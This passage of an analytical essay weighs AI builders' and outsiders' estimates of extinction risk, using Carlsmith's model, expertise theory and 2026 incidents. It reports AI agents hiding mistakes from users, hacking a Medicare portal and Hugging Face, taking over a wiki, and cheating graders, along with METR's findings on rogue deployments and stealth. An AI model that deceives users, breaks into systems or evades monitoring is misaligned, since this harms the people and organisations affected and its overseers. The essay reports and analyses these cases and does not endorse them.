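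Some of Carlsmith's inputs are also out of date. AI has improved so quickly since 2021 that 65 percent now looks low for the first step, and companies have strong incentives to build such systems. Treating both steps as certain leaves 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or 9.9 percent. That is very close to Hubinger's figure, but partly by coincidence, because Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070 and includes outcomes that people survive. The calculation is more useful for showing that, once both sides accept that very capable systems are coming, they can disagree only about the systems' aims, human control and the consequences.

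### Whose skill bears on each link

Model researchers and chip designers have the most to offer on whether people will build very capable systems. Researchers know what training can produce, and chip designers know how much computing power factories can deliver and when. Huang is an authority on computing supply, but his best-known remark about the limits of AI is less informative than it sounds. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth*, he went on to say only that he did not expect such an AI "next week", which few people would dispute.

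Alignment researchers are best placed to judge whether systems will pursue unintended aims. Carlsmith worries that developers choose systems by how they behave in tests, without directly controlling or understanding their objectives, so a system might behave well in order to be released. Yet he gives the alignment problem a probability of only 40 percent, partly because he expects testing to catch many faults, and partly because lawsuits, regulation and public anger would make companies reluctant to release a doubtful system. The second reason depends on how companies and courts would act, and machine learning researchers have no special insight into that.

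Carlsmith relies largely on history to judge whether people could stop a misbehaving system. Nuclear accidents led the United States and other countries to build less nuclear power, nuclear weapons spread less than he would have predicted in 1950, and ethical objections have kept people from cloning humans. Climate change makes him pessimistic about international cooperation. Historians and political scientists can judge these comparisons better than he can, and security specialists know more about removing an intruder that can copy itself. Views about control are also one of the main differences between people who give high estimates and people who give low ones. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, sorts speakers by whether they think external controls are sufficient, ranging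 from those who think they are to those who think nobody can solve alignment.

Whether the result would kill everyone is mainly a question for biologists, epidemiologists and people who study food and energy supplies. Carlsmith mentions biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, armed drones, and attacks on food, water, air and climate. Killing everyone is a very different task from killing most people, because it means reaching people on remote islands and crews at sea. Carlsmith also notes that a system might gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling useful services, in which case it might have no reason to kill anyone.

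Forecasters have no special knowledge of any link, but they have practice in turning mixed evidence into probabilities. That practice could help most in combining the links into an overall estimate.

### The argument for deferring to builders

The argument for giving builders' estimates the most weight is that builders know the systems best and that the risk depends mainly on how the systems behave. If both are true, builders should give the best estimates of the risk.

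Builders know current models best, but they have very different skills. Coxon works on pretraining, which teaches someone more about how to make a model capable than about what goals a very capable model would have. Hubinger's job is much closer to that second question. AI researchers in general vary widely in how well they know the safety arguments.

The word "systems" also means different things in the premises. Builders know the systems they have already trained, and both Hubinger and Coxon consider the extinction risk from those low or absent. The systems that might kill everyone do not exist yet. Knowledge of today's models helps only as far as future ones resemble them, and nobody has experience with a system that can outwit its makers at everything.

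The claim that the risk depends mainly on how the systems behave is weaker still, because two people who agree completely about the systems can give estimates that differ by a factor of 18. Both might accept Carlsmith's first four probabilities, which give a 13.5 percent chance that power-seeking AI does more than a trillion dollars of damage. If one thinks that governments and companies would then regain control in 19 cases out of 20, her estimate of existential catastrophe is 0.135 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.6 percent. If the other thinks they would fail nine times in ten, his estimate is 11.6 percent.

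A builder could reply that enough intelligence makes everything else irrelevant. Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, however well the chimpanzees organise, and a superintelligence would have the same power over human governments. Carlsmith takes this comparison seriously but thinks it is far from conclusive. He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Developing new technology also takes laboratories, workers and physical experiments, which could slow down even a brilliant planner.

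Much therefore depends on how quickly AI improves. If AI systems automate their own development and their abilities jump within months, people will have little time to learn from early failures, and the systems' behaviour could decide almost everything. If abilities grow gradually, the response of governments, companies and the public matters much more. Builders are well placed to judge the speed of progress, but not especially well placed to judge how far intelligence would help a system against armies, power companies and health services. Their knowledge is a good reason to defer to them on what AI systems can do and how they are likely to behave, but a poor reason to accept their estimates of the overall risk of extinction.

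### Speaking outside one's field

Experts commit what Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassing when they pass judgement in another field where they lack competence. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Trespassing is harder to notice on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields. Explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs, for example, takes palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers. Whether AI will cause human extinction is clearly a hybridized question too.

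Ballantyne argues that experts who lack another field's evidence or skills have a reason to be less confident, unless they have a good defence. He examines three possible defences: the other field has no relevant evidence or skills, the expert's own evidence already settles the question, or the expert's skills carry over to the other field. He thinks experts who judge questions outside their field can rarely rely on any of these.

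When Huang speaks about alignment, he uses the first defence. He has said that the extinction warnings have no basis in science, and in July he complained to Axios that "science fiction" was influencing policy in Washington. Ballantyne accepts this defence against astrology, but says it usually takes considerable work to establish that a field is worthless. Huang doesn't do this work in the quoted remarks. He has also made something like the charge of trespassing himself. Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*, reported his criticism of fellow executives who issue apocalyptic warnings. If they are wrong to speak so confidently beyond what they know, then so is Huang.

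An AI researcher who estimates humanity's chances of survival is also trespassing on other fields. The most likely defence is that careful reasoning about AI carries over to reasoning about pandemics, wars and governments. Psychologists have found that skills carry over best between similar tasks. In one experiment that Ballantyne describes, schoolboys fired BB guns at an underwater target. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. There is much less evidence that skills carry over to very different subjects.

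In one study, historians and high school students evaluated conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington, which opened the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other subjects still did better than the students. By analogy, a safety researcher's opinion on whether governments could contain a rogue AI is probably worth more than a layperson's and less than that of someone who has spent years studying governments. Coxon wrote, in the post TechSpot quotes, that Anthropic believes no one else will act responsibly and so races to get there first. He is a good witness to what his colleagues believe, but he has no special authority on whether they are right about everyone else.

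Ballantyne's idea has critics. The blog essay *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The challenge is fair here because if alignment researchers could claim the whole subject of AI risk, they could dismiss every critic as a trespasser. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassing by people with relevant skills and evidence is defensible more often than most philosophers think, provided those people also know when and to whom to defer.

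Ballantyne himself suspects that nobody can answer most important questions without trespassing on other fields. He recommends working with people from those fields or making only conditional claims. Carlsmith partly followed the first recommendation. He thanks 22 people for comments, including Hubinger and Christiano, but most of them came from AI safety or the organisations that fund it. Christiano's warning in September is conditional, so readers have to take less on trust than they would with a bare percentage.

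### When to trust intuition

Most p(doom) figures are closer to hunches than to calculations. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein tried to work out when an expert's hunches deserve trust. They expected to disagree, since Klein had spent his career studying experts with excellent intuition and Kahneman had shown how often intuition fails, but they mostly agreed. They concluded that the subject must be regular enough to predict and that the expert must have had a chance to learn those regularities.

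Klein's fire commanders met both conditions. After more than ten years of real and simulated fires, they usually thought of a single plan, ran through it in their heads and acted on it. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns could also detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. By contrast, when Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army as a young man, he felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain when making them.

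A researcher who has watched many training runs gets regular feedback, so they may have very good intuition about what the next model will be able to do. An alignment researcher gets feedback on how current models misbehave in tests, but none yet on systems more capable than their testers. Huang gets prompt feedback from the chip market. No one gets feedback on human extinction, because it has never happened and no one would be left to learn from it if it did. Coxon's assurance that AI developers "earnestly believe" in the danger is therefore good evidence that they are sincere but poor evidence that they are right. The same is true of Huang's confidence that the world will not end.

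Kahneman and Klein also warn that people are inconsistent. In a 1970 study they describe, 29 clinicians used personality tests to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. A formula fitted to each clinician's decisions almost always did better than that clinician on new cases, because it treated similar cases the same way. Carlsmith's central estimate varied by a factor of ten after he had written a long report on the subject, so a figure in a social media post is unlikely to be steadier.

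The two conditions apply to intuition, but an explicit argument can be useful without meeting them. Readers can replace one of Carlsmith's percentages with their own and see how the result changes, which they can't do with a bare "10 percent" or "0 percent".

### Huang, LeCun, Hinton and Hubinger

Huang's expertise helps him judge how fast computing power will grow, and therefore when very capable systems might arrive. If his estimate of zero risk for 2030 rested on that expertise, it would deserve some weight. But his optimism seems to rest on people's ability to control AI, and on that subject he is a well-informed businessman who has shown no specialist knowledge in public.

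LeCun is a better guide to the technology. He has spent decades on machine learning, and his claim that large language models won't lead to human-level intelligence lies within his field, though the rapid improvement of those models has so far counted against it. Even if he is right, the danger might only come later, from a different kind of AI. But his claim that extinction from AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust also depends on how likely a nuclear holocaust is, which his training doesn't equip him to estimate.

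Hinton helped invent the methods behind current models, so his opinion that machines may overtake people deserves serious attention. His estimate of 10 to 20 percent deserves much less, and he himself calls such figures a wild guess. Given Kahneman and Klein's conditions, one would expect roughly that answer from an honest expert on a question without feedback. His frankness is not a reason to prefer someone who sounds more certain.

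Of the four, Hubinger is the best placed to judge whether AI systems will pursue unintended aims, because he works on that question daily. His statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence concerns his own field and company, so a reader would need strong evidence to reject it. His estimate of "more than 10 percent" also depends on judgements about how governments would respond and whether anyone could survive, and he has not explained how he reached them. A biologist or a security specialist could reasonably accept everything he says about alignment and still give a very different number.

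## What builders can see that outsiders cannot

Hubinger may have seen evidence at work that supports his estimate but that he isn't free to publish. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) treats that possibility as a reason to believe people like him. Its reporters had talked for months with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who sounded more and more worried. Axios thought it reckless not to take them seriously, since they see models before the public does. The argument relies on private evidence, meaning unpublished facts a company knows about models, tests or incidents. So much of this evidence came out in 2026 that outsiders can now judge what it was like and how long they had lacked it.

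### How long outsiders waited

Builders' most obvious advantage is access to unreleased models. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, test their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out on 19 May, nine to thirteen weeks after the assessment period. By then the companies' lead over the public had mostly gone. According to URIBurner's machine-written summary (2026), METR found that none of the shared models was significantly more capable than the best models publicly documented by that date.

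Builders also see what goes wrong in training. While OpenAI was training its GPT-5.6 models, several copies wrote instructions into their own summaries to hide mistakes from users. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* dates the discovery to 9 July 2026. OpenAI published the case about ten weeks later, in mid-September, along with five others. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* dates the earliest of the six to October 2025, so outsiders did not learn of it for about eleven months.

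Failed safety tests can become public faster, because a company has to explain why a model is late. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra around the end of September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. The article doesn't date the tests, but the results probably became public within weeks, since the previous version had come out about a month earlier.

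Plans for the next systems are harder to trace. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI had paused training of its upcoming model, Astra, for two weeks and was still holding back a larger run for a later model. According to a passage that Zvi quotes, the reason was that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Outsiders learned of the pause after it had ended. It is unclear how long OpenAI had been planning the larger run.

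Among the things builders can see and outsiders cannot, undisclosed incidents are the best documented, thanks to the Australian parliament. On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that the government later released. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where government staff found the message a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters about it on 24 September, Australian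 time, and said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

The public did not learn of the breach for 97 days. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had apparently not noticed it either. OpenAI then took 29 days to write to the agency, and the Australian government took another 14 to tell the public.

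It was not unusual for OpenAI to learn of incidents late. Forlini (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026) counted 19 incidents on the company's disclosure page by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The four newest were all from June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. An OpenAI researcher who estimated extinction risk in July could not have taken those three into account. Outsiders sometimes knew first. Martin (*OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, 2026) reported that OpenAI learned of its agents' July hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from Hugging Face itself. Fortune (2026) described agent activity that outsiders found in a log on a public Vanderbilt University web page.

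In other cases OpenAI did know and kept quiet. Its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026, and the public learned of it from Reuters in early September. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. Companies therefore largely choose what to disclose, and these delays are known only for the evidence that came out. OpenAI itself warned that its reports were incomplete and did not show how often its models misbehave.

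### What insiders say about the gap

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how serious the risks are, but have only weak obligations to share any of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. They asked the companies to end agreements that forbid criticism, create an anonymous way to report risks to boards, regulators and independent experts, and protect staff who go public when other channels fail.

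The letter followed a wave of departures from OpenAI. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Leike said on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that Kokotajlo gave up equity so that he could criticise the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported Altman's later statement that in May 2024 OpenAI had removed clauses that let it take back stock options and required employees to keep silent. If someone left before then and has not criticised the company, their silence is therefore poor evidence that they had no criticism to make.

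According to Harici, Coxon said that top executives and senior researchers speak cautiously in public but voice the same fears as his in private. Fortune reported that Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". If they are right, builders are more worried than their public statements suggest.

But staff can be privately afraid without having evidence the public lacks. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, told Fortune that Coxon was "not revealing non-public information" about either company's practices, and that his case rested on broad ideas. The staff's fear should change a reader's estimate only if it comes from something the public hasn't seen.

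### Does access explain the high estimates?

Suppose an outsider who has read everything public gives extinction a 1 percent chance, and a builder who started from the same estimate now gives it 10 percent. Their odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, so what the builder saw must have multiplied the odds by 11. Other people with the same access should reach similar estimates, and outsiders' odds should rise by a similar factor once a company publishes the evidence.

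Builders at different companies agree up to a point. While working at OpenAI, Mikita Balesni wrote that AI was ">10% likely to kill all humans", in a post that Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. That matches the figure Hubinger gave at a rival company, though Balesni set no deadline. Altman has called even a 10 percent risk of extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable", but he did not give that as his own estimate. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind support Amodei's call to slow development, but other AI executives see no need for it, as Martin notes.

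The agreement is looser among staff as a whole. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, counted 1,386 signatures on a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and guessed that the signers made up 8 to 10 percent of all frontier laboratory employees, which implies a workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. Some of those who did not sign may share the signers' fears but dislike petitions or worry about their jobs, and many probably never see a safety test. The signers did not have to endorse any probability of extinction.

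Estimates also vary widely within one company. In 2023 Kokotajlo put the chance of doom at 70 percent, while Leike, also at OpenAI, gave only a range of 10 to 90 percent. The odds at 70 percent are 21 times the odds at 10 percent, so two OpenAI employees could differ by more than the factor of 11 that access was supposed to explain.

Outsiders have had plenty of new evidence since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, but few of them gave comparable numbers before and after. Hinton did, and his estimate fell rather than rose, from more than 50 percent in 2024 to between 10 and 20 percent three weeks after the disclosure. Huang was dismissive in both July and September. Bengio used the new evidence to argue on 11 September that automated graders had probably rewarded successful cheating in earlier training, which made more cheating likely, Forlini reports. He was inferring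 why agents misbehave, and he gave no new estimate of extinction risk.

Christiano's opinion seems to have changed most, at least about timing. According to Chivers, he told readers in September that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". But he was joining OpenAI's board that same week and had worked at a government testing institute, so it is hard to tell whether public or private evidence changed his mind. An outsider who already expected AI agents to misbehave would also have had little reason to change their opinion, so the lack of change counts only modestly against the builders.

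If people inside AI companies had seen decisive secret evidence, it ought to show in what they say after they leave. Kokotajlo said he quit because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly once it neared human-level AI. Leike complained about priorities and a shortage of computing power for his team. Coxon accused two companies of recklessness. All three were talking about how companies behave, and none described an unpublished result that would justify a particular probability, though confidentiality agreements may have stopped them. Still, Kokotajlo gave his 70 percent estimate in 2023, long before the models and incidents that alarmed people in 2026, so those can't have been his reason for it.

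Access probably explains much of the builders' unease about current models. It explains rather little of the size of their numbers.

### Outsiders with partial access

METR offers a better test than employees, because its staff see internal models without working for the companies. In its pilot with the four companies, it also saw the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", but could not make them hard to remove. A rogue deployment is a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's June 2026 progress report, the agents could finish some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within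 months.

These findings are consistent with both Hubinger's belief that present models pose little risk of extinction and his worry about later ones. They do not include a probability of extinction, although METR's staff could have given one if their access were enough to estimate it.

METR acknowledges the limits of the arrangement. Any company could have left the pilot without the public knowing. Companies could remove non-public information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It takes no payment from them but accepts free use of their models.

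The terms were stricter when OpenAI brought in outsiders to study the Hugging Face attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises instead of the planned two. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and excluded earlier incidents that occurred during training. It could also redact non-public information, and it limited their public report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company had more than a hundred. Even so, they obtained about 1,300 transcripts and praised OpenAI's openness.

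The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, depends on companies in a similar way. Anthropic gave it the Mythos 5 model in April 2026 but withheld Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September for approved partners only. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that similar American organisations did get access and that Anthropic had not explained the decision. Later in September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the Institute would miss new models from both companies. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, suggested to the BBC that the US administration might be telling companies to cooperate less with allies, so Anthropic may not have been hiding anything. In June the administration had temporarily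 barred foreign users from two Anthropic models. British officials lost access to the newest systems while Anthropic's own staff were warning about what would come next.

Outside evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak, who all worked on safety or alignment. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in the post, which Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints in full. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company had accused him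 of speaking too much to outside safety groups. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that he denied sharing intellectual property.

OpenAI says all three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted by Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, and that it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included keeping outside evaluators. It has not published the evidence that would let anyone check its account against theirs. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". If employees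 have to guess, many will say less, and outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a laboratory's silence means it has nothing to report.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

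### What a chip supplier sees

Huang has private evidence too, but it is commercial: order sizes, delivery dates, and the plans customers share so that chips arrive when their data centres are ready. He probably knows earlier than almost anyone outside Anthropic and OpenAI how much computing power they expect to have in 2028. Large orders would suggest that very capable systems could arrive before 2030, which would do little to support an estimate of zero for that period.

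A chip supplier cannot tell from its orders how a laboratory's models behave. On 14 and 15 September the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $600 billion as traders feared that slower AI development would mean less spending on chips, Hindustan Times reported. Shares recovered after, among other things, Amodei and Altman stressed that a slower pace would not mean less investment. If they are right, a laboratory can stop training a misaligned model without changing its chip orders, and its supplier may see nothing unusual.

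### From private evidence to a probability

Builders can have private evidence about what unreleased models can do, how they misbehave, whether monitoring catches them and how much AI is speeding up AI research. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that it saw "early signs of potential acceleration" and was less confident than before that the risk from automated research was low, according to a BBC report carried by Nairobi Law Monthly. Builders' views deserve extra weight on these matters, and therefore on timing. But their evidence is incomplete. OpenAI missed many of its incidents for months, and Anthropic concedes in its draft share prospectus that it can learn less about the safety of models that can recognise a test.

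No laboratory has unpublished facts about how governments would respond to an AI system that escaped control, or about whether anyone would survive. Even if private evidence proved the first four of Carlsmith's six steps, his probabilities for the last two would put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.4 × 0.95, or 38 percent, and the chance of extinction would be lower. Hubinger's access therefore supports only part of his estimate of "more than 10 percent".

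Private evidence also becomes a weaker reason to defer to builders over time. In the cases that came to light in 2026, outsiders waited between a couple of weeks and about eleven months to see the evidence. A builder whose high estimate in 2023 rested on unpublished evidence should by now be able to point to at least some of it in public.

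## Money, status and selection on both sides

If Huang is right that builders issue warnings for "ulterior reasons", the warnings can be explained without assuming that builders have private evidence. His own reassurance is open to the same suspicion, since he sells AI chips. But saying that a speaker has an interest can mean three different things. He may have a motive to say something, and so may lie or exaggerate. He may have a motive to believe it, and so make an honest mistake. Or there may be a selection effect, where he owes his position to opinions he already held, in which case a group of honest people can give a false picture of what informed people think.

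Lying, wishful thinking or selection could explain the cancer-drug reports that Goldman cites, in which drug-company funding was associated with more favorable conclusions. Some researchers may have shaded the truth, others may have hoped the drugs worked, and the companies may have hired people who already favored the drugs. Comparing what people say in public and in private helps detect lying, but not wishful thinking or selection. Coxon and Benton's report that Anthropic's staff voice the same fears in private is therefore evidence only against lying.

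### The charge against builders

Huang's version of the charge changed over the summer. In July 2026 he told Axios that some companies hoped for "regulations to their advantage". In September, Hong reports, he said they were "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". Both could be true if the companies wanted a special AI law to replace ordinary liability, but he didn't say so, and he admitted that he did not know their motives. He inferred a hidden reason because it made no sense to him that the people who build AI would warn about it. A simpler explanation is that builders believe their warnings and carry on because they expect someone less careful to build it if they stop.

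Other critics have made the more specific charge of regulatory capture, which means that an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). An Nvidia spokesperson had already used the term "regulatory capture" that summer, complaining of lobbying "against open source", meaning models that anyone may download and change (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*).

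The economics behind this charge are sound. Suppose a law made every developer spend $100 million a year on safety tests. Anthropic took in $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who cites its share prospectus. The tests would cost it about 0.3 percent of that revenue, while a start-up with $50 million in revenue would have to close or sell itself. Anthropic could sincerely want the law for safety's sake and still profit from it.

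Warnings may also work as advertising, because a product that could end civilisation must be powerful. A commentary on The State of AI, a small website, argues that for years Anthropic could use existential risk to stand out from its competitors with unusually little downside. Some critics give political explanations. Trump called the September warnings a "sick conspiracy", and Chinese state media called Anthropic's position a response to Chinese competition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. Both governments want their own country to win the AI race, so neither is a disinterested judge of a call to slow down.

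Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus for a public share sale. Coxon's post followed in September, and the shares began trading about ten weeks later, in November. This timing is weak grounds for suspicion because builders warn so often. Amodei has given figures in public since 2023, so a sale on almost any date would have come soon after a warning of some kind. The summer's hacking incidents were also an obvious trigger for the warnings of September 2026.

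### What the warnings cost

Warnings can also hurt a company. After a disaster, a lawyer could quote the chief executive's words to prove that the company knew of the danger. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that it may not be able to insure itself against such claims, because even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Customers can also leave, and the two that supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 had no long-term contracts, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). In the same article, investment analyst Trevor Noren says misbehaving models give small investors "every reason to question" whether the company can keep growing.

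It is hard to say whether the warnings help Anthropic more than they hurt it. The company tries to win business customers by stressing how careful it is, so a warning that frightens one buyer may reassure another. The share price offers a rough check. Investors had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion, but the sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and it ended its first day of trading at $1.3 trillion, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Slower growth in the third quarter may explain the shortfall by itself, but if the warnings were meant to raise the price, they did not work very well.

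If talk of extinction sold products, one would also expect more companies to try it. The heads of the larger technology companies mostly did the opposite. In June 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED that he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving, and later that year Jeff Bezos of Amazon said that AI was more likely to save people than destroy them. Altman moved in the same direction as his company grew. In June 2015, while setting up OpenAI, he said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world. By November 2023 he had a famous product, and he said he didn't think humanity would go extinct. He may simply have changed his mind, but the sequence is awkward for anyone who thinks that money makes executives gloomier. (A cynic could reply that in 2015 he needed to attract worried researchers, and that by 2023 he needed customers.)

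On a podcast in July 2025, Amodei rejected the accusation that he thinks only he can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the industry, calling it the "most outrageous lie I've ever heard", Lichtenberg reports. He also explained why he wants AI to advance. His father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 to about 95 percent within the next three or four years. That loss makes it hard to see him as someone who enjoys frightening people. It also gives him a strong personal motive to believe that AI's dangers are manageable, because otherwise he would have to give up the cures.

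A company's conduct is usually better evidence than its denials, and Anthropic's is mixed. Some of its harshest critics come from the AI safety community. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, critics accuse the company of lobbying against independent regulators, whistleblower protections and enforcement before harm occurs, while pretending to support regulation. If they are right, the simple version of the capture theory, that Anthropic wants heavy rules to crush its competitors, is wrong, because the company would not lobby against rules it wanted. A subtler version, that Anthropic wants only the rules that suit it, could still be true.

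Anthropic has also loosened its own safety commitments. In September 2023 it promised to define the safeguards for its fourth risk level before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without having fully defined those safeguards, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 policy in October 2024 and that its current policy does set capability thresholds for the fourth level. In *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, Wang and Soni (2026) report that the company released a new version of Opus in September 2026, ten days after Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and that safety work took about 6 percent of its research computing in a sample week in July.

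Six percent seems little for a company whose head of alignment research, Hubinger, puts the chance of human extinction above 10 percent, but he doesn't set the budget. A company that fears falling behind less careful competitors may also race to build AI while believing its own warnings. The safety commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincere but calls the company hypocritical, because he thinks that by building AI it makes it acceptable for anyone to do so. This moral objection gives no reason to doubt the staff's estimates.

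### Coxon's shares

Coxon's resignation is the best evidence of sincerity from any builder. Axios reported that he left Anthropic after four months, and that employees have to stay for six before any of their shares vest. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Several researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety before him, but they had worked for years and presumably kept their stock.

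He still owned shares in OpenAI. If warnings of extinction are marketing for AI, they promote OpenAI's products as well as Anthropic's, so he had something to gain. At Stanford University on 9 November, he called the shares "blood money" but said he liked money, and people on social media ridiculed him. A few days later he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard. Because the promise came two months after his warning and under public pressure, it is weak evidence about his motives in September.

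He also gained an audience of millions, and people can want status as much as money. But he told AFP in November that he was "very surprised by everything", and the attention had visibly worn him out. And few people give up a well-paid job and unvested shares to argue for something they think is false.

He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but that he sometimes noticed excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China that helped to justify pressing ahead. Someone who wants to keep building AI has a motive to believe that everyone else would do it worse.

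### The charge against Huang

Huang owns about 3.61 percent of Nvidia, according to Onmanorama's *Nvidia CEO and co-founder Jensen Huang steps down* (2026). His stake was worth $144 billion in November 2026, when the company was valued at about $4 trillion, so a 10 percent fall in the share price would cost him more than $14 billion. Nvidia, the main supplier of the AI boom, has also invested in the biggest laboratories and the cloud companies that serve them. If governments slowed AI development because they feared extinction, Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips, and the mid-September sell-off showed that traders thought so too.

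Jensen Huang's financial interest in Nvidia does not depend on his job. He resigned on 12 November after reports about his private life and was chief executive again by 23 November, according to CBS News' *Trump says "no reason to believe" Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia* (2026). In between, he had no job there to protect but presumably still owned his shares.

When CBS News asked why people should trust him, given that stake, Huang replied that Nvidia succeeds only if companies deploy AI safely and would lose value otherwise. His reply works well for ordinary faults. If AI agents kept deleting customers' files, they would stop buying, and Nvidia's sales would fall within a quarter or two.

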